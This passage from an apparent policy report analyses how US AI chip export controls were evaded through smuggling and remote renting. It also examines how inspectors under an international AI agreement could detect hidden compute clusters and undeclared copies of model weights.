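No government has yet offered AI developers a safe harbour, so the nearest real test of whether compute moves when rules cover only some places is the American export controls on advanced AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep these chips out of China while letting companies sell them in most other countries. Chinese companies have responded by buying smuggled chips, renting chips in data centres abroad, and using weaker chips that were still legal to export or made in China.

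### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls and issues export licences. Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad until November 2026, while the rules on which chips they could buy changed several times.

| Date | What the United States did | What Chinese companies could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send advanced chips to China | Nvidia's A800 and H800 |
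| October 2023 | Restricted those too, and covered Chinese companies' purchases abroad | Nvidia's H20 |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Mostly Chinese chips |
| July 2025 | Lifted the H20 restriction | The H20, until China's own government restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case | The H200, with a licence |
| November 2026 | Restricted large-scale renting to Chinese companies abroad | No major change |

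Chip designers adapted quickly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the 2022 rules limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia slowed those links in the A800 and H800 while keeping arithmetic speed about the same. The 2023 rules limited arithmetic more strictly, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance but unusually fast memory.

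In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend export controls on AI chips to nearly the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, left sales to 18 allies almost unrestricted and gave most other countries a chip quota for 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts each quota at roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count against the quota, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

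That exemption applied to each buyer in each calendar year, so ten buyers who ordered the maximum every year for three years could have doubled their country's quota. As safeguards, BIS required exporters to sell directly to the final owner and obtain a certificate that the owner was within the limit. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether buyers would have split their orders among nominal owners.

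BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026 and closed part of the renting gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and data centres that share work count as one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

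### Smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026), the best recent estimate, puts the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts from the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legitimate supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for allegations that may be wrong, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the likely sales per seller.

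The first method's estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its central assumption is that investigators noticed about 25% of the diversion. If they noticed 80%, the 282,000 detected units would imply a total of about 350,000. If they noticed 10%, the total would be 2.8 million.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, although they explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China in the indictment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted but allows that none may have reached China.

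Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90% range of 193,500 to 1.3 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI reused some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

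Trade data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of price to computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is rough because customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but it is large for a single route. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found far less in documents that named the chips, including 50 shipments worth $13.4 million. Smugglers have little reason to describe their cargo accurately, so the amount found in these documents is best read as a minimum.

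The timing suggests that the controls caused much of the smuggling. The analyst Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy the H800. He said industry sources described large operations by early 2024. Smugglers reportedly brought more than $1 billion of chips into China during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, and Epoch AI says demand on the grey market seemed to fall when the ban ended. But the most popular smuggled chip during the ban was Nvidia's B200, which is far more powerful than the H20, so many of the buyers were doing more than replacing the H20.

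### Chips rented abroad

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could use chips abroad that they could not import. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes them renting capacity in several places, including Southeast Asia. The legal position may have been less clear, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS has now made "significant but contestable assertions" about the status of some earlier arrangements.

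Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report. If the report is accurate, the engineers carried data and model weights across the border without moving the chips from a commercial data centre.

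ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate includes clusters built for Chinese companies, mainly in Southeast Asia, capacity elsewhere, and an allowance for undiscovered deals. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. ChinaTalk considers remote access the least certain part of its count.

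By these figures, renting already provided about 36% of the compute available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates a smaller share, with renting that could provide a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

It is also unclear how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large-scale training because of delays in communicating with distant data centres. A reader replied that delay should not prevent training, and that China's restrictions on exporting user data are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader's argument seems stronger for training, because a developer can put the data and the chips in the same building, as the engineers in Malaysia reportedly did.

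### Legal and Chinese-made substitutes

ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents (range 395,000 to 570,000). About 400,000 of these came from chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the controls. ChinaTalk is more confident in this estimate than in any other part of its total because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

These totals measure arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only about 224,000 H100s. But for running finished models, an H20 is arguably better than an H100, according to ChinaTalk. Counting each H20 as one H100 for that purpose would add nearly 1.3 million H100 equivalents to China's legal imports. The controls therefore denied China much less capacity to run AI than to train it.

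Chinese manufacturers supplied another 904,000 H100-equivalents (range 560,000 to 1.1 million), as estimated from company reports and Epoch AI's data. Huawei made more than three-quarters of these. It is uncertain whether the chips perform as well as their specifications indicate.

Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. American restrictions explain some of the shift to domestic chips, but China's restriction on H20 imports in 2025 shows that its government also wanted local suppliers. China's manufacturing capacity limits the shift, partly because the United States also controls exports of chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that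 Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much as the United States.

### How much moved compared with how much was denied

The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of the compute inside China. Neither share measures how far smuggling offset the controls, because that depends on how much China would have bought without the controls, which nobody knows.

The table below uses three assumptions about how many chips Chinese companies would have had without export controls. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The amount denied is what Chinese companies would have had minus the 1.36 million they bought legally or made in China.

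| Assumed Chinese share of world compute without controls | Amount denied | Replaced by smuggling | Replaced by renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.64 million | 40% | 63% |
| 20% | 2.64 million | 25% | 39% |
| 30% | 4.64 million | 14% | 22% |

Smuggling and renting together replaced everything the controls denied if we assume a 15% share, but little more than a third if we assume 30%. The range for smuggling alone is almost as wide. Under Epoch AI's low and high estimates, it would have replaced between 11% and 61% of the amount denied in the middle row. The calculation also assumes that without the controls, Chinese companies would have made as many chips and rented none abroad. If they would have made fewer, the amount denied would be larger, and if they would have rented some abroad anyway, less of the renting would count as displacement.

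The controls probably reduced China's share of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that this share had fallen over time. American companies were also spending heavily, so the controls may not account for the whole decline.

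A national total doesn't show which companies get the best chips. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans companies from exporting to China. If DePue is right, some of China's leading developers obtained the hardware the controls were most intended to deny them, even though the country as a whole remained short of compute.

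### Cheap power and local demand

Data centres in Southeast Asia and the Gulf might have grown even without export controls. Brookings reports that American developers face delays in getting permits and grid connections, and that some counties have moratoriums on new data centres. Operators also want to be near their users, who notice slow answers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicts that cloud companies will go where power is cheap and governments offer incentives.

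These reasons explain much of the growth in the Gulf, where the American government supported the largest projects. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Most of the renting in ChinaTalk's estimate is in Southeast Asia.

Malaysia's imports are harder to interpret. The country imported $6.45 billion of graphics chips in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* considers whether the country was building a cloud industry or passing chips on to smugglers, and also mentions companies buying before the diffusion rule took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with that rule, so a rush to buy in March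 and April would be displacement in time, even if every chip went to a lawful Malaysian data centre.

The new rule could help show whether Chinese demand or cheap power drove Malaysia's data centre growth. If it was Chinese demand, construction should slow there and perhaps speed up in countries where BIS enforces its rules less. If it was cheap power, American companies should keep building, since they are exempt from the new licence requirement for Malaysia. It is too early to tell, because operators that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would make their growth easier to explain.

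### Why denial is a poor test of protection

The export controls offer Chinese companies no protection in return for declaring their chips. In the owner's choice model, a safe harbour makes the declared site more attractive, but a company that declared a cluster of smuggled chips would only invite an investigation. The case therefore cannot show whether a promise not to attack would lead owners to declare hidden clusters.

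China also never agreed to the controls. Reselling restricted chips is legal there, and journalists found 70 to 100 sellers advertising them. The smugglers had to deceive American officials and suppliers, but their customers had little to fear from their own government. If China had signed an agreement to control the chips, its government would have promised to find them, though it might hide them instead.

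Enforcement was weak as well. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice diversion and prevent access through the cloud, but give them no means of doing any of these. BIS officials could rarely enter the buildings where the chips were kept, whereas a safe harbour would have inspectors inside.

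The case is more useful for deciding where a zone's boundary should lie. By the central estimates, Chinese companies got about 1.5 times as much compute from renting as from smuggling, and renting required no secret building. An AI agreement that counted only the chips on each member's territory would miss the work that Chinese companies did in Johor.

Some evidence also suggests that a legal option reduces illegal trade. Large-scale smuggling appeared after the H800 became unavailable and seemed to ease when the H20 returned. This is the closest the controls come to testing a safe harbour, where owners can get much of what they want without hiding. The H200 licences may provide a better test because they come with conditions. The Federal Register text limits shipments of each product to China to half the amount sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen their customers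 and block unauthorised remote access. The H200 orders were still unconfirmed when ChinaTalk made its estimate.

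## How undeclared AI computing could be found

American officials often could not tell where exported chips had gone. Inspectors under an AI agreement would have the same trouble with chips owners kept outside the declared sites. In the owner's choice model, some owners will hide their assets no matter how safe the zone is, unless rivals are likely enough to find them. The chance of finding hidden AI chips depends on several search methods, some already in use and others years from being reliable.

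### Three checks, and the one that a safe harbour leaves out

Baker and colleagues divide verification into three main checks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing work is what the owner claims and follows the rules, that the owner has accounted for all the work done on known clusters, and that no unknown clusters exist.

To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat random segments of it on chips they trust and see whether the results roughly match. They could then test the finished model against the rules. To look for undeclared work, they could compare the computing time a cluster can supply with the time its declared work used. Suppose a declared cluster has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared work accounts for only 6.5 million of these, and power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, the owner has 700,000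 chip-hours to explain, enough to run about 970 chips on other work for the full 30 days.

Both checks require access to the building, which a safe harbour provides. Inspectors could install the meters, repeat the training segments and compare the building with its construction plans to check for hidden rooms, although much of the equipment still needs development. None of this would help them find a cluster in another town. If a protected zone were closed to inspectors, they could not use these checks even on the declared clusters.

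A cheat will usually choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration, an 80% chance of catching undeclared work in a known cluster, and a 30% chance of finding an unknown cluster. An owner who can choose freely will build the unknown cluster, so inspectors have only a 30% chance of detecting the cheating, and better meters in the declared buildings would not raise that chance.

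Inspectors could look for unknown clusters in at least seven ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon some of them could be ready, and Ansari rates others.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat | In use |
| Power records | Unusually high electricity use | Usable now for rough estimates |
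| Supplier records | Purchases of specialised data centre equipment | Usable now if suppliers disclose them |
| Chip tracking | Chips missing from where their owner declared them | A register could be ready within a year |
| Location checks on chips | Chips far from their declared site | At least two years away as of late 2024 |
| Inspection of suspect sites | Chips in a particular building | Possible now with the host's permission |
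| Informants | Any secret project that involves enough people | Possible now |

### Looking for buildings

Civilian researchers already find data centres in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a modern AI data centre can be distinguished from a warehouse or factory by its combination of large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of newly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

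In that case, a news report had narrowed the search to one county. Epoch AI also relies on company announcements and on permits, which often list the number and size of the backup generators. The owner of a secret cluster would try to leave none of these clues, so the same methods would probably work less well against a government than they have for commercial sites.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database, which concentrates on large, recent sites, covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Some buildings are hard to recognise even in good images. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects designs like this to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and give off more heat.

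Satellite images can also be used to check what owners declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared commercial announcements with satellite images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee. It found inconsistencies at both and concluded that nobody should rely on official timelines and permits alone.

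Infrared sensors can detect a data centre's waste heat, and electricity companies already meter large customers. Ansari considers both methods good enough for rough detection, but neither can distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing without further evidence. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. A government hiding a computing cluster may also control the electricity company, and could keep the site out of the records or supply it from a private power plant.

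Supplier records could also expose an undeclared data centre, which needs many specialised components besides chips. A large order for cooling equipment with no declared destination, for example, would be suspicious. But owners can forge documents or buy through intermediaries, as the chip smugglers did, so Baker and colleagues treat supplier records, satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to stronger methods. Combining them can still help, because an owner who tries hard to avoid satellites has to hire more contractors, any of whom might talk.

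### How large a site has to be to stand out

According to Epoch AI, a site with 100,000 H100s became the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024. The chips in such a cluster draw about 70 megawatts. Teague and colleagues estimate that servers and networking equipment bring the total to about 150 megawatts, while scaling up Scher and Thiergart's figure for a smaller cluster gives 120. A reasonable round number is 130 megawatts, which is as much electricity as about 120,000 American homes use.

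The largest operating site in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, at New Carlisle, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, roughly eight times what this cluster needs. Colossus 2 was second, with about 946 megawatts. By then, a cluster that had set the world record two years earlier was medium-sized.

Such a site would still be hard to hide, but the same computing power takes less electricity every year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, chips two years newer than the H100 could do the same work on about 51 megawatts, and Epoch AI finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to locate.

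Researchers disagree about how small a facility must be to escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but that the search becomes intractable as the size threshold falls. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which counts only buildings whose owners openly call them data centres.

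Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They think searching for buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, but not if much smaller ones do. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, which they consider too little power to reveal it. They also assume an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on deceiving inspectors, which may explain much of their greater caution.

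### Many small sites instead of one large one

Many small sites are harder to find than one large one, even if they contain the same number of chips in total. Each small site gives off less heat and takes up less land than the large one, and it uses no more electricity than many ordinary businesses. Inspectors also have far more buildings of that size to rule out, and finding one site does not necessarily lead them to the others.

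MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of Scher and Thiergart's paper, points out that monitoring only large data centres would give cheats a reason to spread their work among smaller ones. The monitoring would then displace computing into smaller facilities as well as into other locations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) say that advances in distributed training are weakening the assumption that a leading AI project needs one large, visible cluster, although such a project still needs a great deal of compute. Teague and colleagues consider underwater data centres a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement.

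One response to dispersal is to lower the cluster size at which owners must register. This brings more small sites under inspection, but also universities, small companies and eventually people with powerful home computers. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that each reduction makes tracking harder and more intrusive. A lower limit also doesn't help find owners who fail to register.

Another response is to limit memory as well as speed. Most proposals define a cluster's size by how many calculations it can do per second. But the memory attached to its chips also affects how large a model it can train, and two equally fast clusters may have very different amounts of memory. Rahman therefore recommends that owners register a cluster if it exceeds either limit. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and lowering the size limit only if that is not enough.

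Chip accounting reveals the same number of missing chips whether they are in one large building or several hundred small ones. Suppose factory records show that a country has received a million AI chips. Inspectors count 940,000 at declared sites and confirm that owners have destroyed another 20,000, which leaves 40,000 missing.

The weakness of this method is counting error, which grows with the total. A 1% error would be 10,000 chips in that country and about 200,000 across the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. The larger figure is twice as many as in the record-setting cluster of 2024.

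### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and buildings but rely mainly on chips. They doubt inspectors could find every building that matters, and they argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. More than 80% of data centres' electricity use in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors who had to visit every medium-sized data centre would spend most of their time in irrelevant ones. Some would house classified government networks, which no state would willingly show to a rival.

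The supply of chips is also much easier to monitor than the supply of buildings. Almost any construction company can build a windowless shed, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. These factories depend on machines that only a few companies can build. Scher and Thiergart think tracking these machines could prevent secret chip production for years.

Officials would register each chip at the factory, and owners would report every sale and move. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, check that a random sample of the chips was there, and install cameras to detect any removals between visits. If 5% of the chips on a site's register were missing, inspectors who checked 60 at random would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. If only 1% were missing, they would find one missing about 45% of the time, so detecting small diversions would require much larger samples.

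This works best for new chips. For existing ones, the register would start from incomplete information, since about 4.5 million leading chips have no identified owner in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Barnett also notes that smuggled chips may lack the sales and financial records that investigators would use to trace them. A government that expected an agreement could also stockpile chips before it took effect.

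Koopmanschap and Barten, however, note an advantage of tracking. If a good register keeps new chips from reaching unmonitored owners, inspectors need to carry out the difficult search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement begins. After that, the hidden stock can only shrink as chips fail.

#### Chips that report where they are

Location checks could make the register less dependent on visits. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different countries can narrow the area, though not to a particular building. A government might accept these checks more readily than visits by foreign inspectors, because they reveal only roughly where the chip is.

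A registered chip proves its identity with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another computer answer in the chip's place, and the register would still show the chip where it was supposed to be. According to MIRI, the security of current chips is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. If a chip stops answering, it is also hard to tell whether it is broken, switched off or in a secret location.

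Baker and colleagues describe a stronger safeguard: chips that block forbidden work and resist tampering. Inspectors would have less need to find a hidden cluster, because its owner could not use it to break the rules. But the chips would have to withstand attacks by the best engineers a government could hire, and researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chip companies on small budgets. The chips would also give whoever controlled the permissions great power over other countries' computing, so several parties might have to approve any decision to block a chip.

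### Inspectors and informants

An inspection can settle whether a building contains AI chips, but somebody has to suspect the building first, and the host must let inspectors in quickly. In Iraq, even short delays at the gate gave officials time to remove evidence. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find uranium particles after the equipment is gone, but an emptied server hall may show only that somebody ran computers there, not which ones.

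Military bases are the hardest case. Barnett expects some governments to keep AI chips at sensitive sites and refuse to include them in any count. Exempting those sites from an agreement would create a closed protected zone large enough to hide a forbidden project. Even a government with nothing hidden on its bases would struggle to prove that to its rivals.

Informants can reveal an undeclared data centre regardless of its size or how much heat it gives off. Developing a leading AI model has usually taken hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 95%. With 30 people,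 it would fall to 26%.

In practice, the chances that different workers will inform on a secret project are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff, watch them and punish their families. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular private meetings with inspectors, which would make it harder for an employer to keep witnesses away. If AI systems do most of the engineering, however, a secret project needs fewer people who might inform on it.

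Inspectors could also interview staff who do not intend to inform, since a false story may contain contradictions. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors for this purpose, because governments could easily abuse them. National intelligence agencies can recruit informants and intercept messages without the host's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from such agencies rather than from its own inspections. But sharing a spy's report may endanger the spy, and countries that distrust the agency that supplied it may not believe it.

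### Whether there is enough time

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. The conclusion is stronger because it rests on the pessimistic assumptions that developers can divide training among distant sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. One version of their plan would put purpose-built monitoring equipment in data centres and create a separate computing facility that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without seeing each other's secrets.

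This plan depends on the owner's cooperation, so it suits declared clusters better than hidden ones. Harack and colleagues expect methods that need no cooperation, such as satellite images and spying, to show only the broad outline of a rival's activities, including its investment in chips and power. A reader can therefore share their optimism about verification and still have considerable doubts about finding a well-hidden cluster.

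Barnett, who works at MIRI, fears that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Chips are spreading, some of them without records, and better algorithms let developers do more with each one. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If an owner had hidden a tenth of the chips that a forbidden project would need today, those chips would be enough after about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster rate. A single search at the start of an agreement would therefore give only temporary reassurance, unless governments also restricted research into more efficient algorithms. Barnett regards progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could still recover many hidden chips if they had the political will.

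Ansari is concerned about how long the tools would take to build, because the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to measure and report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, a total of five and a half to eight years. By then, chip production may be spread across more factories, which would make it harder for governments to insist on the new designs.

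Much of the disagreement about timing comes from the choice between making new chips and adding devices to existing ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could develop a tamper-resistant device to fit beside existing chips in one to two years, then produce and install it in about another year. Harack and colleagues give a similar schedule. But inspectors can fit the device only to chips they have already found, so this faster approach does little about the hidden chips that worry Barnett.

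The two sides also have different standards of success. Barnett wants to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, because no government could prove afterwards that it had deleted every copy, so even one undetected project would be a failure. An agreement that aimed to slow a race or limit the largest projects could tolerate some hidden chips, as long as nobody had enough of them to gain a decisive advantage. On present evidence, inspectors have a much better chance of meeting this lower standard.

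Governments might therefore agree only to limits they can check. They did this with nuclear tests in 1963, when negotiators failed to achieve a complete ban. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the treaty left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for decades. An AI agreement that covered only large data centres would also need less intrusive inspection, but its members could continue the restricted work in smaller ones.

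## Model weights: why a secure site cannot prove that no copy exists

Inspectors can account for chips, tanks or drums of uranium because an item they find at its declared site cannot also be at a hidden one. They cannot account for model weights this way because an owner can copy the file perfectly.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, small enough to carry on a single drive. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading openly released models are about this size.

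### What inspectors learn from finding the weights

Suppose a plant's records show that it made 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, and inspectors weigh 100 kilograms in its store. If the records are right, none of that uranium is anywhere else. Inspectors cannot rule out other copies of model weights this way. They can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file at a declared site to confirm that it is the right model, but the fingerprint would be identical if 50 other copies existed.

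Displacing weights therefore means keeping an extra copy elsewhere, with nothing missing from the declared site. The owner also gives up much less than by displacing a cluster. In the model of the owner's choice, hiding a cluster meant losing the benefits of declaring it, but an owner who hides a copy of the weights still has the original in the protected zone.

Developers make copies of a model before it is finished. Barnett explains that they normally train a model by running many instances of it on different chips and save numerous intermediate versions. A developer who saved one version a day during a 90-day run and kept them all would have 90, the last few nearly as capable as the final model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that many people end up with access to a model's weights because so many teams work on it. In a talk called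 *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. These copies help explain why Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that nobody can memorise a terabyte or read it out over the telephone, as a spy could with an idea for a better algorithm. A terabyte is also harder to move out of a data centre unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. But that finding doesn't cover secret copies made by the owner, which are not theft. Barnett expects extracting weights from secure hardware to be much easier for developers than for outsiders.

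### What a safe harbour for weights could include

Most security equipment protects an owner from thieves, but under an AI agreement the owner's rivals would also need protection from a dishonest owner, who controls the building and employs the guards.

| Measure | Who gains assurance, and of what | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure data centre | The owner, that outsiders are unlikely to steal the weights | Copies that the owner makes or already has |
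| Traffic log | Rivals, that they can later check what left through the monitored cables | Other ways out, undeclared sites and earlier copies |
| Encrypted storage | The owner, that a stolen file is useless without the key | Who holds the key, and any unencrypted copies |
| Deposit with a neutral holder | Rivals, that a known version is available for testing | Whether the depositor has another copy |

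#### Secure data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special facilities for inference (running a finished model). Engineers would divide each facility into strictly separate parts, use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and prove mathematically that the most important components work as designed. RAND thinks developers could build these centres now with proven technology. Because the centres would have few outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

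Training and research are harder to protect because staff constantly change the software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft standard for protecting this work too, with a target date of 2028 or 2029. It is meant to withstand a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the most sensitive weights in isolated "weight enclaves", require two people to approve critical operations, and physically limit how fast data could leave. At a limit of one megabit per second, chosen here for illustration, a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days to get out.

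Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave to one building but let an owner have several enclaves and move weights between them on encrypted drives. An owner could therefore meet the standard and still have copies in several cities. A rival would need a separate agreement on the number of enclaves and a way to check that number.

#### Logging what goes in and out

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. A log of its traffic could provide part of the monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between the computers and the outside world. It would calculate a fingerprint of all the data passing through and send only the fingerprints to the rival. The owner would store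 the data.

If the rival later questioned some of the traffic, the owner would have to submit the stored data to a separate verification facility, which would check it against the fingerprints and the agreement's rules. The rival would not see the data. The owner could also watch the line that carries the fingerprints to make sure nothing else left on it.

Of the four measures, this one does most to protect rivals from the owner. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. But nobody has yet tested the full design, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that some hidden communication would still be possible. The design also depends on the monitored cables being the only way for data to leave, so inspectors would have to control the doors and search for other equipment. It does not cover computers at undeclared sites,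 and its log cannot reveal copies made before logging began.

#### Encrypted storage

*CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format for weights. A thief could copy the entire file but could not use it without the key. The design does not protect the service that manages the keys, which it assumes is trustworthy.

Encrypting the weights in storage is not enough, because chips have to decrypt them to run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the processor. The hardware also lets an outsider verify which program it is running. Anthropic describes its version as a way to show that only servers verified as trustworthy can read the data.

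Gekker and colleagues also propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them. Users would receive the model's answers but could not extract the weights. The device is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues think it could support international verification, though someone would have to decide who creates and holds the keys. If two rival governments each held half of a key, neither could run the encrypted model alone, but this would restrain the owner only if no unencrypted copy existed.

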